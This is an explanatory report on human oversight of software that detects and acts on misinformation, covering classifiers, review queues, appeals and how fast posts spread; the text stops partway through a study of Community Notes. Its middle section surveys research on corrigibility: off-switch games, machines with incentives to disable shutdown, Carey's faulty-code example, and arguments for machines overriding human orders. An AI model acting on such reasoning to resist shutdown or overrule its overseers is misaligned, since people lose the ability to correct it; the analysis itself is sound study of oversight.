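# Human oversight of automated systems that detect and respond to misinformation

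## What do these systems do, and what counts as human oversight?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who posts it knows it is false. The large social media platforms use software to look for it because no workforce could read everything their users post. The same software often acts on what it finds by removing a post, showing it to fewer people, labeling it, attaching a note or writing a reply. Software that both finds suspected misinformation and acts on it is an automated response system.

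People still work in nearly all of these systems. Some approve or reject single decisions, while others hear appeals, write the rules, or rate the corrections that fellow users propose. Human oversight is the general name for this work. Software can act on a post almost at once, but it makes mistakes that a person would notice. A person needs minutes or days to review the post, which keeps spreading in the meantime.

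### One false post, from upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a TikTok video that falsely tells viewers in one city that polling day has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. TikTok describes most of what would happen next in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which it filed with the state's attorney general, and in its public guide *Combating harmful misinformation*.

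Software examines the video's keywords, images, title, description and audio before anyone can watch it. Davies (2025), in *How journalists’ knowledge and AI can help fight information disorder at scale*, distinguishes two techniques, matching and classification. Matching finds copies by comparing a post with stored fingerprints of material that people have already judged. Classification handles new material with a model, called a classifier, that scores each post for how likely it is to be false or to break a rule. Developers usually train classifiers on many examples that people have labelled.

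The industry shares large fingerprint databases for terrorist material and child sexual abuse images. Davies found no equivalent for misinformation, so detection relies heavily on classifiers. Many of the clues they use are indirect, such as writing style, punctuation, the ratio of images to text, the age of the account and its number of followers. These clues can show that the video resembles others that turned out to be false, but not whether polling day has moved. Some systems extract the claim and compare it with earlier fact checks, which helps if a fact-checker has already checked it.

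A system acts on a post or sends it for review when its score passes a threshold, and a platform can set a separate threshold for each. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Facebook described much the same arrangement in *How We Review Content* (2020). TikTok uses automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as those involving nudity and youth safety. The polling video would almost certainly go to a human reviewer.

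A post giving a false polling date would first go into a queue for human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. Before Meta ordered posts this way, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless. Software also sends each post to a reviewer with the right language and expertise, as Meta explains in *How technology helps prioritize review*. The false polling date would rank high for harm but, in its first minutes, low for speed of sharing, so its place in such a queue could change by the hour. As a backstop, TikTok's software may send a video to moderators once it has many views.

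TikTok then sends possible misinformation to specialist moderators, who decide whether the claim is accurate, false or unverifiable. They may isolate the claim with help from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can research a claim, judge it and write a correction. Versions that also process images can extract a claim such as "polling day is now Wednesday" from a longer video. The moderator then looks for the claim in a database of earlier fact checks. If it is new, it goes to one of TikTok's 18 partner fact-checking organisations, whose staff judge the claim but take no action on the video. While they work, TikTok may keep the video out of the For You feed, its stream of recommendations. TikTok says technology alone can handle some cases, such as repeats of a claim already debunked. This is called claim matching, which automatically applies one human verdict to other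 posts that make the same claim.

After receiving the verdict, the moderator applies the rules. An accurate video stays up and remains eligible for recommendation. TikTok removes a harmful false video or limits its reach. If nobody can establish whether a video is true, TikTok may label it "unverified" and keep it out of the feed. The uploader gets a notice and can appeal, and a moderator decides the appeal.

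Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its software, so a correct decision about the polling video also improves the classifier, while a wrong one presumably makes it a little worse.

All of this is the companies' own account of their work. Davies reviewed the transparency reports that platforms publish under an Australian industry code and found no error rates for the software and very little information on how often it decides without a person.

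### Why the queue is long

Because most posts are not false, even a good classifier can flag more posts wrongly than correctly. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are false. Its classifier catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 9,000 posts correctly and 49,500 wrongly.

- False posts flagged: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- Legitimate posts flagged: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500
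- All posts flagged: 58,500, of which 9,000, or about 15%, are false

At two minutes each, reviewing the 58,500 flagged posts takes 1,950 hours, or about 244 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers spend about 85% of that time on the 49,500 legitimate posts that the classifier flagged by mistake (false positives). The classifier also missed 1,000 false posts (false negatives), which no reviewer sees unless a user complains. If the platform removed everything flagged without review, it would take down the 49,500 legitimate posts along with 9,000 false ones.

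An overall accuracy figure hides all this. Kayyali explains that accuracy is the proportion of all classifications that were correct. The hypothetical classifier scores about 95%, but one that never flagged anything would score 99%.

Raising the threshold shortens the queue but lets more false posts through. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at a higher threshold the classifier catches only 60% of false posts but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the others. Reviewers get 10,950 posts, more than half of them false, and finish in 365 hours. The classifier misses 4,000 false posts, up from 1,000 at the lower threshold.

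### Why falsehood is harder to judge than nudity or spam

Two minutes a post is also optimistic. A reviewer can usually recognise nudity by looking and spam by its repetition, but to judge the polling video, they need to know facts that are not in it.

Meta acknowledges in its *Misinformation* policy that nobody can list the false statements a ban on misinformation would cover, because facts change and people differ in what they know. Meta can specify what its ban on graphic violence covers, so even people who disagree with that ban can follow it. A plain ban on misinformation would not give users useful notice of what is prohibited, and Meta could not enforce it because it lacks perfect information.

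Platforms sometimes have to decide before the facts are settled. Davies recalls two cases. During the 2020 US election campaign, the *New York Post* published material from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and some platforms removed mentions of the story because they suspected Russian operatives had fabricated it. The laptop was genuine, and Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, later said that blocking the story had been wrong. Some companies also banned the claim that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, which regained credibility in mid-2021, though it was not proven. Both were policies that people at the companies chose, rather than classifier errors, so putting a person in charge does not by itself solve the problem of unsettled facts.

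Some sentences look like factual claims but are not. One of Meta's examples is a woman announcing that her husband has won Husband of the Year. Satire, exaggeration and sincere opinion are all phrased as assertions, and a classifier trained on wording has little other information to distinguish them from factual claims.

Much false speech is also lawful, including many false claims about diets or senators, so a platform that removes it has to justify the removal under its own rules. By contrast, the law can require a platform to remove child abuse images, and few people object when it deletes spam, even if the spam is legal. "Disinformation differs from other content issues", TikTok wrote in an early report, explaining why it used models to help find suspected cases but left moderators to confirm and remove them.

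### What a mistake costs

Suppose polling day really had moved because of a flood, and the system classified the video as a hoax. The damage would depend on how the system responded.

Removal is the strongest response. If a system wrongly removes a video containing a true warning to voters on Tuesday, a successful appeal on Thursday restores the video, but too late for the people who would have seen it on Tuesday. Davies, drawing on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, adds that authoritarian governments press platforms to remove criticism by calling it misinformation, and that removing a post doesn't address what made people receptive to it. Platforms mostly prefer milder responses. Meta removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. The second category includes false voting dates.

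Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The platform can easily lift the restriction, but an author who sees a small audience may not know the reason, and people do not appeal against decisions they have not noticed. This has led to complaints about "shadowbanning", which the journalist Bari Weiss fuelled in 2022 when she reported from Twitter's internal messages on a practice called "visibility filtering". TikTok partly addresses the problem by letting users appeal when it makes their content ineligible for recommendation.

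A mistaken label does less harm because the mistake is public and readers can still see the post and judge it for themselves. The harm depends on the type of label, though. A link to the election office barely affects the author, whereas a screen that covers a video until the viewer clicks works more like demotion.

Unlike most labels, an attached note gives a specific correction. In Community Notes, the best-known such system, users propose notes on misleading posts, and other users' ratings determine which notes appear. A wrong note puts a false correction under a true post. The platform can withdraw the note quickly, but people who have read it and moved on will not see the withdrawal.

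In a direct reply, the system responds to the post or the person with its own text. The reply leaves the original post unchanged, so a mistake doesn't silence anyone. But a mistaken reply adds a new falsehood to the conversation, perhaps a fluently written one. Deleting the reply has the same weakness as withdrawing a note.

Platforms have changed how they decide which posts are misleading. Meta and TikTok paid professional fact-checkers. In Meta's programme, outside organisations rated the accuracy of posts, and Meta labelled the false ones or reduced their reach. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending the programme in the United States. Agence France-Presse, a major partner, had no warning, according to Davies, and PolitiFact said that more than 5% of its revenue came from Meta. Meta replaced the programme with its own version of Community Notes, a system that began as Birdwatch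 on Twitter, now X. It uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. TikTok followed with Footnotes in July 2025 (Tubefilter, 2025). Meta still works with fact-checkers outside the United States, and it asked its Oversight Board, which advises it on content policy, where it should not introduce notes there. In *Community Notes PAO*, its response to the Board's March 2026 opinion, Meta said it would consider the Board's criteria, which include withholding notes where they could cause harm until Meta has reduced the risk. Meta now also uses LLMs for a second opinion on some posts before it acts, and on X, automated accounts that use LLMs propose notes for human raters to judge.

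### Where the person stands

People use the term "human oversight" for quite different jobs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defined it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as requiring at least one person to actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene where necessary.

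With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. TikTok's moderator has this role when deciding whether to remove the polling video. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its actions. For example, an employee might monitor automatic removals as they happen and switch off a rule that has begun to delete news reports.

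In after-the-fact review, a person examines an action once it has taken effect, through an appeal or an audit. Appeals depend on somebody complaining. Audits of a busy system usually cover a sample of its decisions, and the EDPS points out that an error outside the sample can go unnoticed and that even an error inside it may already have done harm.

In the fourth form, people set the rules and thresholds beforehand and the system applies them. TikTok's staff do this when they add keywords or revise the instructions that tell the software what to look for. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did it on a much larger scale in January 2025, when he announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". One such decision affects an enormous number of posts without anyone having to look at them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for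 trustworthy AI* name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Rule-setting is closest to human-in-command, in which people decide whether, when and how to use a system.

A large platform uses all four forms at once, on different posts and at different times on the same post. Asking whether a human is in the loop is therefore useful only about a particular action, not about the platform as a whole.

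The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Rule-setting has the widest reach, but on its own it seems to fall short of the EDPS's definition of human oversight because nobody evaluates the resulting decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight "meaningful" only if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The operator needs proper training and the authority to overrule the system. Following Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS lists four conditions. For a content moderator, these are roughly a working control that restores the post, enough information to judge the claim, real freedom to disagree with the software, and the intention to decide correctly rather than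 just clear the queue.

Organisations can fail to meet these conditions while keeping a person formally in charge. The EDPS cites the Polish employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the power to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were running by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

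## Why does the literature on human-compatible AI say a machine should defer to people?

The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight mostly concern the person overseeing the system. Researchers who work on human-compatible AI instead want to design a machine that accepts correction because its own calculation favours doing so, and not only because someone has added an external control.

The best-known statement of the case for deference is *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argues that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat their actions, including switching it off, as evidence. Researchers worked out the mathematics with robots in mind, so anyone who applies it to misinformation has to add assumptions.

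### The trouble with a fixed objective

Developers usually build an AI system to pursue an objective fixed in advance, such as winning at Go. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model and considers it a mistake. He argues that outside the laboratory, people have very little chance of specifying what they want completely and correctly, and compares this to stories in which someone granted three wishes by a genie uses the third to undo the first two. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which the best strategy for a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

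A person who sees this happening can try to switch the machine off, but the fixed objective can give the machine a reason to prevent that. The machine cannot achieve anything once it is off, so if it can disable the switch, doing so will usually score higher than leaving the switch alone, almost whatever the objective is. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This behavior requires only a goal and enough ability to plan, not a survival instinct.

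An ordinary misinformation classifier has no means of stopping a moderator from restoring a post. But a weaker form of the problem could still affect the people who work with it. If a company rewarded a team for the number of posts its software removed, the team would have a reason to dislike successful appeals.

Russell's own example from social media concerns the algorithms that select content, not those that moderate it. Platforms typically design these algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they already like, but Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by moving users towards extremes. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the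 European Union and NATO.

According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an algorithm has an incentive to change users' opinions only if the content influences those opinions and the changed opinions affect the clicks that count towards its objective. Designers can do little about the influence, but they can change the objective. The algorithm would also have to plan beyond the next click, since one that only maximizes the chance of an immediate click gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month. And changing people's tastes is hard, while showing them what they already like gets clicks immediately.

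CITRIS, a University of California research institute, later described a study by a Berkeley-led group that included Russell. The group found that certain recommender systems manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood, and it proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that stay closer to how a user's preferences would naturally develop. The mechanism therefore seems real, but a finding about certain recommender systems is much narrower than a claim about the fate of NATO.

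The same reasoning extends easily to misinformation, which Russell's example does not cover. If false posts attract clicks, the feed's objective favours them, and moderators who remove them one at a time do not change that objective.

Russell proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. He counts commands, permissions and even inaction as behaviour.

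### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these ideas into a formal model, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set of states of the world, which both players observe
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
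- a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences, which only the person knows
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive
- a starting probability distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

In an assistance game, the machine's reward is exactly the person's reward, but the machine does not know what the person values. Economists have long studied a related problem, in which employers cannot fully control employees who have desires of their own. The machine in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so the two players differ only in the information they have.

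The person has a reason to teach the machine θ, because both gain when it learns θ. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a strong preference would then make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

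A moderator's decisions could provide information in the same way, although the paper does not discuss moderation. If a moderator restores a post and records that it was a joke, the software could learn something about a whole class of posts, and much more than it could from the restoration alone. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions, as Meta's are, only learns to predict those decisions. It does not keep a range of hypotheses about what people want from moderation or look for evidence to distinguish between them.

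Such a system would be difficult to build. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation. This is far easier than the general two-player case but still hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the required planning as still intractable while a machine is running, and solves the game exactly only where a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments were tiny, with ten or fewer possible preference settings and goals such as collecting lemons on a small grid. That project scaled up to an environment with about 10^400 settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for both players to learn strategies with approximate performance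 guarantees, a problem it describes as previously unexplored. For now, the assistance game is more useful to a platform for reasoning about deference than as a system to install.

### What an off switch is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of deference to one decision. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over it, and it can do one of three things:

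- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch

A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). The machine does not know U, so it has to compare averages, weighted by probability and written E:

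- value of waiting: E[max(U, 0)]
- value of the better option without asking: max(E[U], 0)

Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U], the expected value of acting unasked, and 0, the value of shutting down unasked. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. When researchers say that the machine has an "incentive" to defer, they mean only that waiting has the higher expected value by the machine's own calculation.

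The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, the expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The game also leaves out any downside to getting this information, whereas a false post can keep spreading during a review that takes a day.

In a hypothetical example, a system has flagged a post for removal. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the post is false and harmful, in which case removing it would be worth +1, and a 0.3 probability that the post is legitimate, in which case removing it would be worth −1.5.

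| Choice | Removal would help (0.7) | Removal would harm (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unasked | +1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Leave up unasked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | +1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The perfect reviewer adds 0.45, which is exactly the harm prevented: 0.3 × 1.5.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of post it is, the right removal goes through with probability 1 − e and the wrong one with probability e. Asking is then worth

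0.7(1 − e) − 0.45e = 0.70 − 1.15e

Human review yields more than the 0.25 the system would achieve alone only if the reviewer's error rate, e, is below about 0.39. With a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten, the result is 0.585. With one who decides by coin toss, it falls to 0.125.

A reviewer's mistakes may also run mostly in one direction. A reviewer who restores everything yields 0. One who approves everything the software proposes yields 0.25, the same as having no reviewer, but the platform still pays a salary. This is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it wastes the whole 0.45.

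Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error differently. Their "noisily rational" person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the person is. Someone like this goes wrong mainly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the machine at random.

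*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by another group, called both the normal distribution and this model of error typically unrealistic. It solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of irrationality, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. The group's doubt seems especially apt for misinformation. Wrong decisions do the most harm during elections and epidemics, which is also when the facts are least settled, as the laptop and laboratory-leak cases showed, so reviewers may well err most at those times.

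### Orders from people who are wrong

"The Off-Switch Game" itself includes a counterexample to simple obedience. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, developed this into a general objection. In their model, a person gives an order at each step. The machine infers the person's preferences from the orders so far, and can follow the order or do something else. They proved that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a machine that infers what the person wants does better than one that follows orders literally. In the long run, the worse the person's orders are, the more the machine gains by disobeying them.

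This would be an argument for letting software overrule moderators if the software had the right model of what people want. Milli and colleagues also simulated machines with the wrong model, giving some irrelevant extra features and leaving features out of others. In their standard set-up, the person chose among ten actions based on ten features. Machines with extra features still did better than they would have by always obeying, and they followed orders more often than they would have with the correct model. Machines with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

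Satire could be a missing feature of this kind in a misinformation system, though Milli and colleagues do not make this comparison. Suppose a moderator keeps restoring absurd posts from a humour account. Software that cannot represent satire will find no preference that explains the restorations, so it will tend to treat them as mistakes, and the moderator's corrections will have no effect where the software most needs them.

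Milli and colleagues tried to remedy this with a trial period. The machine obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its model, fitted to a single order, would have led it to follow that same order. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, something is probably missing, and the machine goes on obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when they weren't. The researchers advise aiming eventually for machines that judge when to follow orders, and until then making sure that any mistakes are on the side of obedience.

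People's actions also don't always show what they want. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. A moderator with two minutes per post presumably makes mistakes too. People may also not yet know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a person discovers their own preferences by trial and error, and a machine that treats their early choices as optimal learns the wrong preferences. By analogy, software that treated the platforms' early bans on the laboratory-leak claim as a settled preference would have learned a preference that the companies later abandoned.

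### Faults in the machine's own model

Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. The off-switch result suggests that uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine corrigible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this holds only if the programmers have got everything else right.

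In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the code contains a sign error and the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead, which makes the risky action look better than the safe one whatever θ is. In the 5% of cases where the code is faulty and θ is 1, the machine takes the risky action and loses 50. These cases alone contribute −2.5 to the expected payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever the person orders.

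An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that shutting down would be a mistake and ignores the order. The machine is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but its error is in a part of the code that no evidence about θ will change.

Carey tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that disobeys. This yields 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the point where the switch works if it can find a path around it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial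 gain.

Both sides accept the theorem, and Carey agrees that it applies when the machine's starting assumptions and reward function contain no errors. But he thinks a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on that condition, because its purpose is to work when other things have failed. He would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but his paper does not do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) continues this work by treating shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and adding the requirement that the machine should neither block the switch nor provoke people into using it.

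In moderation, the counterpart to Carey's module is a control that lets a reviewer restore a post or suspend a rule without going through the classifier. Carey does not draw this comparison himself. If a restored post goes back into the same pipeline, the classifier can remove it again and undo the reviewer's decision.

### A machine that has learned enough

A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less incentive to defer as it learns. In the off-switch game, the incentive falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty does. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines grew less obedient over time, until they followed an order only when it was the best option available. Alignment researchers call this objection the "problem of fully updated deference", the title of an entry on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

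The takedown example shows how quickly the incentive to defer shrinks as the system becomes more certain. If the values stay the same but the system is 99% sure that the post is false and harmful, removing it without asking is worth 0.99 − 0.015 = 0.975, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 0.99. The reviewer adds only 0.015, and a reviewer with an error rate above about 1.5% produces a worse result than not asking.

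If the 99% is accurate, there is nothing wrong with this. Few people would want a moderator to approve the removal of every copy of a known hoax. But if an overconfident system reports 99% when the true figure is 70%, the calculation still puts the value of a perfect reviewer at 0.015, when it is in fact 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and making it more deferential than that lost more value as the number of actions it could choose from grew. A platform therefore needs somebody to check the classifier's stated confidence against cases that people have judged independently.

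There are two other replies. The first, in a footnote to *The Off-Switch Game*, is that even a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly might lack some fact that the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. The second is that the machine may never finish learning a person's preferences. Russell points out that people's preferences change with experience, which raises the question of whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035.

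Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a gap that neither reply covers. In their game, the switch is the machine's only source of information. If there were others, a machine might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. A misinformation system has many other sources, including user complaints and databases of fact checks. These make it less dependent on the reviewer, though they don't necessarily make it resist review.

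### Whose preferences?

In all these models, the person who can switch the machine off is also the person whose welfare counts. On a platform, they are almost never the same person, because a moderator works for the company or a contractor, while the moderator's decision affects the author, the readers and sometimes a whole electorate.

The proof assumes that the overseer is also the person who bears the consequences. An overseer allows an action when it is good for the overseer, so if others bear the consequences, deferring can leave them worse off than doing nothing. Suppose the reviewer of the flagged post is a government official. The official approves the removal of every legitimate post the system has flagged, because those posts criticise the government, but only half the false ones, because the other half flatter it. The public gains 0.35 from the removal of false posts and loses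 0.45 from the removal of legitimate ones, for a net value of −0.10. The value would have been 0.25 if the system had removed every flagged post without asking, and 0 if it had left them all up. An audit that used the official's own standards would still find an error rate of zero. The numbers are invented, but real governments do apply this kind of pressure.

A company's interests diverge from the public's less dramatically. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which companies changed real recommender systems to serve values such as diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy, and draws on alignment research for ways to design such systems. It is closer to the subject of misinformation than the work on off switches is, and it shows that a platform can aim at something other than clicks. One proposal it cites, for news recommenders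 alone, lists informedness, autonomy, inclusiveness, participation, decentralisation, representation, deliberation and tolerance as values. A feed that serves informedness might suppress a false post that one serving participation would leave up with a note. Unless a law or a regulator intervenes, the company has to rank these values. Stray and a larger group subtitled *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) an interdisciplinary synthesis, and ranking the values does seem to be a problem that engineers can't settle among themselves.

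Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a machine that serves many people who may want very different things. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, which suggests that people may misrepresent what they want in order to change the result. In one version, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the machine then acts to maximise the total benefit. To mislead the machine, a person has to choose an option they like less, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this keeps people honest.

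Rating notes on misleading posts is a similar situation, although the paper does not mention it. A rater who marks an accurate note as unhelpful because it embarrasses their side loses very little unless the platform penalizes such ratings. The check that helps in the game would be weak here, which is one reason a platform might prefer a bridging algorithm to a simple majority.

Adding up people's preferences also raises older problems, which Russell presents as open questions: how to treat the preferences of evil people, how to treat preferences that people have only relative to what others get, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The theory gives a machine a reason to defer to the people it serves, but someone still has to decide who those people are.

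### Whether it is false, and whether to correct it

A moderator who reviews the polling-day video must decide whether polling day has moved and, if it hasn't, whether TikTok should remove the video, label it or leave it alone. People who say that a human should have the final word treat these as one decision, but the case for deferring to a human is different for each.

In an assistance game, both players observe the state of the world, and only the person knows the preferences. The theory therefore supports deferring to the person on the second decision, about what people want done, but not on whether a claim is false. The off-switch game comes closer to covering that question, because U can include anything that makes an action good or bad, and the inequality holds wherever the person's knowledge comes from. But the game assumes that the person has the knowledge. A moderator who has never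 heard of the local election office does not know whether the video is false, so the theorem gives the machine no reason to wait for the moderator's guess.

The argument for deferring to people on questions of fact depends on whether people or machines are more accurate. A fact-checker who can phone the election office might be more accurate in one case, and an LLM with a search engine in another. The comparison could change with the next model. A more accurate model would not similarly weaken the argument for deferring to people on what to do about a false post, because that decision depends on what people themselves want.

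But the moderator may not be the right person to ask about that second question. Moderators apply rules that others wrote, and good moderators keep their own preferences out of their decisions. The people who set the rules and the public who live with them each have part of the knowledge that the theory attributes to "the human". If that is right, Russell's argument supports human control over rules and thresholds at least as strongly as it supports human review of single posts, though he does not apply it to either.

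The takedown example involves both kinds of judgement. The probability of 0.7 is mostly an estimate of whether the post is false, which software can make and anyone can later check. The −1.5 represents how much worse it is to silence a legitimate post than to leave a false one up. If the people who write a platform's rules changed it to −3, removing the post without asking would be worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and a system acting alone should leave it up, even though the post and the evidence are the same.

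## How quickly must a response come to limit the spread of a false post?

In the takedown example, a correct removal had a value of +1 however late it came. In practice, the value falls by the hour, because removing or correcting a post does little for the people who have already seen it. How fast it falls depends on how quickly people see the post. Outsiders could only estimate this from reposts and follower counts until Twitter began showing view counts on every tweet in December 2022.

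### How fast a post finds its audience

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over eleven hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet received half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets kept gathering views for much longer. In a larger sample that they followed for about half an hour, views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting.

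If the rate of new views halves every 80 minutes, only about 4% of a post's views are still to come after six hours (four and a half halvings, and 0.5^4.5 ≈ 0.044). Six hours is roughly the median time from a Community Note's creation to its verdict, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. That median excludes the time before anybody wrote the note and all the notes that never get a verdict.

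The 4% is probably too pessimistic, though. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the flow of new views falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since posting, and a curve of that kind has a longer tail than steady halving. One that reaches half of the first day's views at 80 minutes is

share of first-day views by minute t = log(1 + 0.2t) / log(1 + 0.2 × 1440)

At 360 minutes this gives 76%, which leaves 24% of the first day's views still to come.

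These were also ordinary tweets, with a median of seven views after half an hour, and the researchers did not account for tweets that go viral days later. Posts that attract corrections keep spreading for longer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) counted reposts rather than views over each post's first 36 hours. Posts that eventually displayed a note took 6.25 hours on average to collect half of those reposts. These are the posts that matter most here, and a reviewer who needs six hours still has about half of the reposts left to prevent, while one who needs a day has very few.

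### What a note does once it appears

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, did this using posts with proposed notes that raters never approved. Between March and June 2023 they followed 40,078 posts, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes, and chose the weights so that its history matched the noted post's until the note appeared. Their estimate of the note's effect was the difference between the two after that.

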